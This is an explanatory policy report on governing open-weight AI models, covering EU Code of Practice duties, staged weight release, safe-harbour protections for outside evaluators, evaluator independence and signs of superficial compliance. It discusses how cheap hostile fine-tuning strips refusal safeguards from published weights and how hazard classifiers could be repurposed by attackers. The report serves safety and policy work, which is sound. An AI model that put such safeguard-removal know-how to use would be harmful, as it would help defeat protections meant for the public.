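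Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the developer must not charge for the model. *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, says a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

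The last row of the table matters most for safety research. A developer whose model falls below 10^25 operations has no duty under these rules to test it for dangerous abilities. But the Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Researchers who can show that an open model is this capable could send their evidence to the Scientific Panel, which can start the designation process by issuing an alert.

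The Code requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". If anyone could train a model to stop refusing harmful requests in an hour, its safeguards may be good enough when the model is hosted and the developer controls fine-tuning, but hardly when the weights are public. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data and initially withholding the weights, so researchers working on either can cite the Code to developers.

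Under the Code, a signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable. An open-weight developer can't recall downloaded copies, so it has to account for future attacks on the model's safeguards before it publishes the weights.

The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once the developer publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than a model anyone can already download. Each strong open release can therefore relax the security duties of other companies, including closed labs. Research on protecting weights is still useful to an open-weight developer before release, because a thief could publish the model before the developer finishes testing it.

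### Registration in China and voluntary review in the United States

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. They require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The measures apply to both open and closed models, as Özcan and colleagues note, but only when someone offers a service to the public in China. In principle, a developer could publish weights without going through this process. DeepSeek and Alibaba run public chatbots in China, so they must go through it for the models those chatbots use.

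The assessment mainly concerns content, intellectual property and users' rights, but it still gives researchers a practical opportunity. A developer's staff already have to prepare and run large sets of test questions in Chinese, so they could add a few hundred on biology or cyberattacks with little extra work if an outside group supplied them in the same format.

The American voluntary review of new models, which the White House completed in August 2026, apparently exempts all open models. Three unnamed people familiar with the policy told Politico about the exemption (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed American reports that open models might still face review after a breakthrough in their abilities (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026).

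The White House had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check how the exemption works. A research group shouldn't rely on this review to get its test used on open models. But it could collect evidence for the possible exception, for example by showing that an open model now matches a closed one that went through the review.

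### Packaging a safeguard so that a developer can use it

If an engineer can't get an outside method running within a day or two, the team will probably move on. Five things make adoption easier.

1. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, should cover the code, the data and any trained classifier. A research-only licence would keep the method out of commercial models.
2. The code should run in software that developers already use, such as Megatron for training large models or vLLM for serving them.
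3. The documentation should give the cost in computing and in lost performance, measured on a model similar to the developer's.
4. The instructions and examples should be in the language the team works in.
5. Small teams need a version that runs on one graphics card and doesn't require a biologist or a lawyer on the staff.

An open licence can also save the researchers work. Companies that supply parts for a high-risk AI system normally need a written agreement with its provider, but Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act exempts those who publish tools under an open licence. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* includes this in its list of exemptions.

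It takes a large test to show that a safeguard does little damage. Suppose the original model and the safeguarded one get different results on 6% of questions, with gains and losses roughly balanced. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in scores is

√(0.06 / 1000) ≈ 0.0077

or about 0.8 percentage points. A researcher who measured no loss could then rule out only losses above about 1.5 points, which might be enough to put a developer off. With 5,000 questions, that limit falls to about 0.7 points.

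The same cost is also a bigger burden for small developers than for large ones. If experts charge $30,000 to label examples for a data filter, this adds 0.6% to the cost of a $5 million training run but 60% to the cost of a $50,000 one. If a group publishes the finished classifier, no developer has to pay for the labeling, which helps small teams most.

### METR's template for developers below the frontier

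METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy with blanks to fill in, written for developers whose models are well behind the strongest. Under it, a developer runs cheap benchmarks first and postpones expensive studies until its model gets closer to a dangerous level. Until then, the developer may treat the model as safe from catastrophic risks if three conditions hold.

1. The model scores below chosen limits on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
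2. It scores well below leading models and human experts on benchmarks related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
3. The developer hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, stricter measures apply immediately, including thorough tests of dangerous abilities, a yearly outside audit, and a halt to development or release if the necessary protections aren't ready.

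METR leaves the limits blank but gives scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and the older GPT-4o 20%. A cautious developer might set its limit at 15%, so a model that scored 12% would pass but a successor that scored 17% would trigger the stricter measures. The developer should have some warning, because it also has to forecast how much training would take a model past the limit.

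The template is undated and defines the frontier by the models of early 2024. Leading open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones, so DeepSeek's and Alibaba's main models would almost certainly fail the first condition. METR warns that its stricter measures may not be adequate for the most advanced developers.

A small company can fail the first condition without training a large model itself. Anysphere built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A start-up that did the same would begin with a model far above the 2024 level, even on a small budget.

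An open-weight developer would also have to change the part about biological weapons. In that part, METR relies on refusals, filters and protecting the weights from theft, which are of little use once the weights are published. The developer could replace these measures with a promise to withhold the weights. The test procedure needs less change, because METR already asks testers to try as hard as an attacker with full access to the weights.

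The template doesn't list any developer that has adopted it. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no safety framework, and Meta wrote its own, so the most likely users are smaller companies. An outside group could help them by replacing the old comparison scores every year, which would take a few days if it used public results.

### Deciding when to publish the weights

Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should publish a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They give no numerical thresholds and want government institutes to develop these with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. They expect open release to remain appropriate for most models. They propose limited access for models that are above the threshold but would still be useful to science. A developer could turn their suggestions into a series of stages.

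| Stage | Who gets access | What the developer can learn | Whether it can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Customers | How people try to misuse the model | Yes |
| Sandbox | Vetted researchers, who never receive the weights | How the model behaves in unusual experiments | Yes |
| Verified download | Researchers with checked credentials | How well safeguards survive tampering | Only if nobody leaks the weights |
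| Open download | Anyone | How people use and modify it at scale | No |

The third stage is riskier than it looks. Suppose each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights within a year, by carelessness or on purpose. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 200 recipients, it is 63%:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

Özcan and colleagues compare verified downloads to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which also check researchers before giving them access. But leaked medical records usually expose the people in them, whereas a leaked model is useful to anyone who can run it. A developer should therefore let only a small group of verified researchers download the model, or offer a sandbox with enough tools for researchers to fine-tune it there.

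Staged release helps only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. Before testing, the developer could commit to withholding the weights if $1,000 of further training raises the model's score on a hazardous-biology test above 50%. An outside group can supply the test and justify the limit. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025, citing safety concerns, which shows that such delays are commercially possible.

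### The dispute over openness

Open weights let outsiders do safety research without permission, and they also spread the technology more widely. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They admit that evidence on the economic benefits of open models is limited, and the estimates they cite are for open science and open-source software in general.

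Supporters also argue that open models help defenders, as in the Hugging Face breach, and prevent a few companies from controlling the market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" in a 2026 letter that Microsoft and Palantir also signed, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Nvidia benefits from open models because it sells more chips when more companies can run their own models.

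Anthropic refused to sign and has the opposite commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a sufficiently capable open model could use public information to help someone spread an infectious disease. Data filtering alone doesn't prevent this, because it fails when the prompt supplies the information.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a release adds to what people can already do. Researchers can inform this by testing a new model against the best open model already available. They should also compare it with a fixed older model, because small steps add up. If each of ten releases is 2% more capable than the last, no single release looks important, but together they raise capability by 22%.

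The Manhattan Institute suggests giving American labs protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the labs would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. This would create steady demand for outside tests, but the fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve each model on time.

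### How adoption fails

A developer may adopt a safeguard and then drop it because it lowers the model's scores. Customers who choose models by performance and price will notice a two-point loss on a coding benchmark, but not better resistance to fine-tuning. The developer may just leave the safeguard out of the next model card, so researchers should repeat the same test on every new version. Researchers can make developers less likely to drop a safeguard by measuring how much it lowers scores before they offer it, and by also offering a milder version that lowers scores less.

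The second failure occurs after release, when people modify the model and their versions lose the safeguard. Nearly all of them are exempt from the AI Act's duties for model providers, because the European Commission counts a modifier as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Undoing a safeguard takes far less compute than that, and the longest run of hostile training in the Deep Ignorance experiment used about a 600th of the threshold. The models there were too small to fall under the Act, but the ratio shows how few such modifications the rule would cover.

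Researchers can find out how common weakened safeguards are by testing a model's most popular derivatives and weighting the results by downloads. Eight unsafe versions out of 20 are a minor problem if they account for 3% of downloads but a serious one at 70%. The developer can publish a short test to run after fine-tuning, along with safety examples to mix into the training data. These can help people who weaken a safeguard by accident, but they won't stop someone who removes it on purpose.

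Publishing a data filter can help attackers, because they can use a classifier meant for removing hazardous text to collect it instead. In the earlier filter example, about 4.5% of the tokens the first classifier flagged were hazardous, and the second, more accurate classifier raised that share to 31%. That accuracy also makes it a better search tool, which could supply the good training data that attackers often lack. A detailed list of hazards poses a similar problem if a beginner can learn from it which techniques matter.

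This kind of misuse rarely leaves public traces, so researchers have to test for the danger before they publish. They could give the list or classifier to a few trusted testers, ask them to find useful hazardous papers, and compare their speed with that of testers who have only a search engine. If the list or classifier saves much time, the researchers can publish the broad categories and measured error rates, and give the classifier itself only to developers and government institutes. Small teams would then have to apply for access, but the researchers could filter their data for them without sharing the classifier.

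## Checking that the work was used and stayed independent

To claim that a regulator or developer used its research, a group needs evidence that the research changed something. It also has to show that nobody with a stake in the result controlled the work. Both are much easier to show if the group starts keeping records before it publishes.

### Tracing a piece of research

1. Fix the claim before publication. The group writes down what its audience should do differently and which features of the proposal it would recognise later, such as a number or an unusual term.
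2. Record the audience's text or practice on that date. This means saving copies of the current draft, policy or test report, because websites change without notice.
3. Compare every later version with that copy, and note what disappears as well as what appears.
4. Look for other sources of the same idea, especially older ones.
5. Ask the drafters where the passage came from before mentioning the research. A drafter who has just seen the paper may agree out of politeness that it was helpful.

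Unusual features are worth recording because a match on a common idea proves very little:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the match if the drafters used the work ÷ chance of the match if they didn't)

Suppose a group starts with a 20% chance that the drafters used its paper. If the new text contains an idea that was certain to appear if they used it and 80% likely to appear if they didn't, the chance that they used it rises only to about 24%. If the text contains a phrase that was 50% likely to appear if they used the paper and 5% likely if they didn't, the chance rises to about 71%. Nobody knows these percentages in a real case, but rough guesses are enough to show which matches deserve attention.

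Each of the five levels of uptake needs different evidence.

| Level | Evidence needed | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A dated document in which the audience names the work | A citation by a campaign group |
| Written into a text | Versions from before and after, with other sources checked | A similar idea that several people had proposed |
| Required | The binding clause, with its exemptions and the list of those it binds | A place among several options |
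| Practised | Logs, reports or dated letters from a named user | A company's promise |
| Shown to reduce risk | Less harm, or fewer successful attacks, than in a comparable case without the method | A better score on the group's own test |

### From a 2024 proposal to Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators meet five conditions. One condition is that they follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

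Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) had asked companies to make a similar promise 16 months earlier in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour protects people from penalties if they keep to agreed rules. Under the proposal, companies would not sue researchers acting in good faith (the legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (the technical safe harbour).

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote an evaluation finding that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Southen is also a co-author of the proposal, so at least one of its authors had a personal interest in the subject.

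The paper also records what companies promised at the time, which is the second step of the trace. Several developers already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

For the third step, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) provides the closest match.

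| | Proposal, March 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Legal safe harbour and technical safe harbour | "Legal and technical safe harbour regime" | No special term |
| Whom it protects | Anyone doing good-faith research under the disclosure rules | Independent external assessors | Independent external evaluators |
| Must not disrupt the service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
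| Must respect users' data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must not use findings as threats | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Must not seriously endanger the public | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Wait before publication | Usually 90 days | At most 30 days | Normally at most 30 business days |

The first draft of the Code called for independent experts to test models before deployment, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the measure on monitoring models after release encouraged bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and support for scientific study. That measure did not include the promise, but its successor in the final Code does.

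Several other sources could explain parts of the clause. Longpre and colleagues credit a 2022 proposal by Abdo and others, which called for a safe harbour for social media research. Rules against disrupting a service or misusing people's data were already standard in computer security, so finding them in both texts is weak evidence that one drew on the other. The word "retaliation" may come from EU law on whistleblowers, since another commitment in the third draft protects a company's own workers from it. The 30-day limit probably has a separate origin, because Longpre and colleagues gave 90 days as the usual period.

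The paired term "legal and technical safe harbour" is much better evidence, because the older sources that Longpre and colleagues describe concentrate on legal protection. Whoever wrote the clause had probably read the proposal or a comment based on it. That person could have been any of hundreds of participants, since the drafters received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) included a separate rating for each measure, so a group that kept its answers can tell which passage it tried to change.

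Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the proposal, was also a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright. The clause probably came from a different group, on governance, led by Marietje Schaake with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Bommasani may have suggested the clause to them, but they may not have needed the suggestion, because Anderljung had already co-written work on outside scrutiny of AI, which Longpre and colleagues cite.

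These three are the people to ask in the fifth step. A neutral first question would be when the group first discussed protection for evaluators, and which documents it was considering at the time. The drafters' published notes explain several changes to outside assessment between the second and third drafts, but not where the safe harbour came from.

The trace therefore supports a claim at the second level of uptake, that the Code contains much of the proposal's idea, but not that the proposal caused this. Proving that it did would require knowing what the drafters would have written without the paper. A proposal chosen because a later text resembles it also can't show how often such proposals succeed.

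Longpre and colleagues have more direct evidence about OpenAI. They report that the company read an early draft of their paper and, in response, extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety. Because the policy changed soon after a known person read that draft, the change is much stronger evidence of their influence than similar wording a year later would be. But the account comes from the researchers themselves, so a statement from OpenAI would strengthen it.

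### What the promise is worth to an evaluator

Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting anyone who followed the rules, whether or not the company had chosen them, because they had seen companies favour well-connected researchers. The final Code leaves out this central part of the proposal. Under Measure 3.5, the signatory publishes criteria and selects the evaluators, so the promise may not cover a doctoral student who finds a flaw through an ordinary paid account. The student should apply for evaluator status before starting, or at least ask the company in writing whether the promise applies.

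The waiting time also grew between the last two versions, from 30 calendar days to 30 business days. For a flaw reported on 1 March 2027, the wait would end on 12 April instead of 31 March, or later if the Easter holidays don't count as business days. Industry pressure may explain the change, since trade bodies had called the third draft's outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. But that complaint was about the assessments in general, and the drafters may have wanted to match the business days they used elsewhere.

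Evaluators also lost some control over their data. Under the third draft, a company needed permission to store and analyse evaluators' prompts and the model's answers. Once a model is released, the final Code lets companies study the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but bars them from training on the test runs without permission. A team that wants to reuse its questions on the next model should refuse that permission in writing.

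For open-weight models, the technical half of the promise is less important, because a company can't suspend the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer. Longpre and colleagues found that outside testers often chose Meta's Llama models for this reason. The legal half is still useful, because the Llama 2 licence let Meta withdraw the right to use the model in some circumstances. Under the third draft, a developer could fulfil the whole measure by fully open-sourcing its model, and arguably skip the promise. In the final Code, publishing the weights counts only as a way to give access, so a signatory such as Mistral must still make evaluators the promise.

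To show that companies follow Measure 3.5, a researcher would need the companies' published selection criteria, the number of evaluators they accepted and the dates when evaluators reported and published their findings. Showing that the measure reduces risk would require more, such as evidence that companies fix serious flaws sooner when evaluators can publish after six weeks.

### Who counts as independent

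The Code protects only "independent external" evaluators. The European Commission's text defines them as people or organisations with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. They must also reach their conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

The definition sets no limit in euros or as a share of income. Free access to a model can't by itself count as dependence, because the Code requires signatories to provide it. Three hypothetical arrangements show where the definition becomes difficult to apply.

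A developer might give a testing group an unrestricted grant of €450,000 when the group's whole budget is €600,000. The group would lose three quarters of its income if the developer stopped paying, so it is financially dependent even if the developer never mentions the results. A €20,000 grant would be harder to judge. The group could survive without it, but it should still have a contract that gives the developer no say over its conclusions. It could also decline to test that developer's models until the grant has ended.

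In the second, a government institute pays a group to test the same developer's model. The group meets the definition, because the government isn't the signatory. But the money may have come from a company through the government, as some of the British institute's grant money does. If the developer supplied a fifth of the institute's fund, and the fund provided half of the group's income, a tenth of that income would come from the developer. The group is unlikely to depend on the developer at that level, especially if the developer can't choose the grantees or cancel a grant. The group still depends on the government, but the definition doesn't cover that dependence.

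In the third, a foundation funded by people who own shares in a closed lab pays for most of a group's work. The Code's glossary doesn't define "associates", and an ordinary shareholder probably isn't one, so the group would pass as long as the lab had no control over the foundation. But if the donors held €2 billion in shares and a bad test result lowered the price by 1%, they would lose €20 million, which could easily be more than they give the group.

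The same arrangement can also distort tests of the lab's competitors. If the group reports that Mistral's open-weight models are dangerous, its donors may gain from stricter rules on open release. The group has no tie to Mistral, so the definition would count it as independent of Mistral. The finding may still be correct, and the donors may care more about safety than about their shares. Readers should know about the shares anyway, and a second team with different funders should repeat any test that could decide whether a model is released. A grant that the foundation can't cancel for several years would also reduce the donors' influence.

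The definition is a reasonable minimum for one company's evaluator but a poor guide to a group's overall interests. A short public statement listing every funder that provides more than 5% of income, known holdings in AI companies, and any right to see or delay results would supply most of the missing information.

### Pressures that come with public audiences

Government funders can limit publication too, and Measure 3.5 doesn't restrain them. The UK AI Security Institute decides on such limits case by case, so a group may have weaker publication rights under a public grant than as a signatory's evaluator. A funder can have good reasons to withhold instructions for an attack, but it can use the same power to hide an embarrassing result. Suppose a group tests 20 models and eight fail. If funders block half of the reports of failures, the public sees 12 passes out of 16, or 75%, when the true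 pass rate is 60%.

The group can guard against this by publicly registering each test before it begins, leaving out sensitive details. Readers would then know that four reports were missing. The contract should let the funder correct factual errors and remove dangerous details within a fixed time, but not change the conclusions.

When a committee keeps its drafts secret, as JTC 21 does, outsiders can't see who changed the text. A researcher on such a committee can disclose their membership in every related paper. If the rules forbid publishing a submission, the researcher can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Once the standard is public and the rules allow disclosure, the researcher can release the file, and anyone can check that it is unchanged by confirming that it produces the same code.

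A funder can also influence research by choosing the question. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic, as funders of the Alignment Project, have steered money away from awkward subjects. But a company could do so without altering any results, and a reader who checked only the published papers would not notice. Longpre and colleagues describe a similar effect even without a grant, when researchers who fear a company's reaction study its less serious flaws. A research group can publish its original proposal next to the funded version, and keep some money from other sources for questions that no funder wants.

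People who help write a rule may later sell help in complying with it. For example, a researcher could persuade the drafters to require a test of AI agents, then found the only company that offers one. The Code creates a milder version of this incentive, because designing a widely used test helps people qualify as evaluators. Test designers therefore gain from rules that require more testing, even when those rules are good.

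According to the third draft, the AI Office chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. That condition did not cover the hundreds of other participants. Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act*, reports others' concern that many people in the process worked, or had worked, for companies opposed to effective EU digital rules, but doesn't document a particular conflict. Bommasani's two roles are documented, but there is no sign that he stood to profit from the safe harbour.

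Rule-writers can disclose their business plans, leave the room when the group discusses a clause they could profit from, and release their method under a free licence so that others can offer the same test. They could also agree not to sell compliance services for a year or two. A longer ban might make qualified evaluators scarcer.

### Signs of compliance in name only

A developer can follow a rule's wording and defeat its purpose. The Code's own requirements help outsiders and officials recognise this.

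| Warning sign | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| A test score without the method | How the provider ran and scored the test, what the tasks were, and how it got the model to do its best |
| A few impressive sample answers | At least five random samples from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks |
| A framework with no threshold that a model could cross | Measurable risk levels, with at least one that the model has not yet reached |
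| A threshold that rises whenever a model gets near it | A dated record of each change to the framework and the reason for it |
| An outside evaluator's name without a report | Any available report, within the limits of confidentiality, and the reasons for choosing the evaluator |
| Outside testing of a weaker or more heavily guarded version | After release, access to the most capable version on the market and to its least restricted counterpart |
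| A list of safeguards without tests under attack | Evidence that the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them |

If a developer's framework includes a promise to stop development when a model shows "catastrophic autonomy" but doesn't say how to measure this, no test result could trigger that promise. A better version might specify a set of 50 tasks, a pass mark of 30 and the measures the developer would take if a model passed. An outsider could then argue that 30 is too high.

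Five random samples can reveal a gross error but easily miss a rarer one. Suppose faulty software ruins 2% of a model's attempts at a task, and the developer counts them as failures. The chance that five samples include at least one ruined attempt is about 10%:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10

With 100 samples, it is about 87%. The AI Office can request that many, and an outside group that suspects a fault can tell the office which test to look at.

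The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have made checking easier. It suggested numerical targets, such as having other teams reproduce half of the tests a provider relies on for its most serious risks. The drafters removed all these targets from the third draft and strengthened the reporting duties instead. Some companies had read the targets as compulsory, and a provider could have met them by having outsiders repeat its easiest tests. Researchers can still use the old targets as a rough guide when comparing providers.

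Outsiders have to be careful with all these signs, because the AI Office gets the full Model Report and the public may see only a summary. A method missing from the summary may be in the report. Small companies may also give less detail. A researcher who finds a warning sign should first ask the company for the missing information, then ask the AI Office if the company doesn't answer. Any public accusation can wait until one of them has had time to reply.
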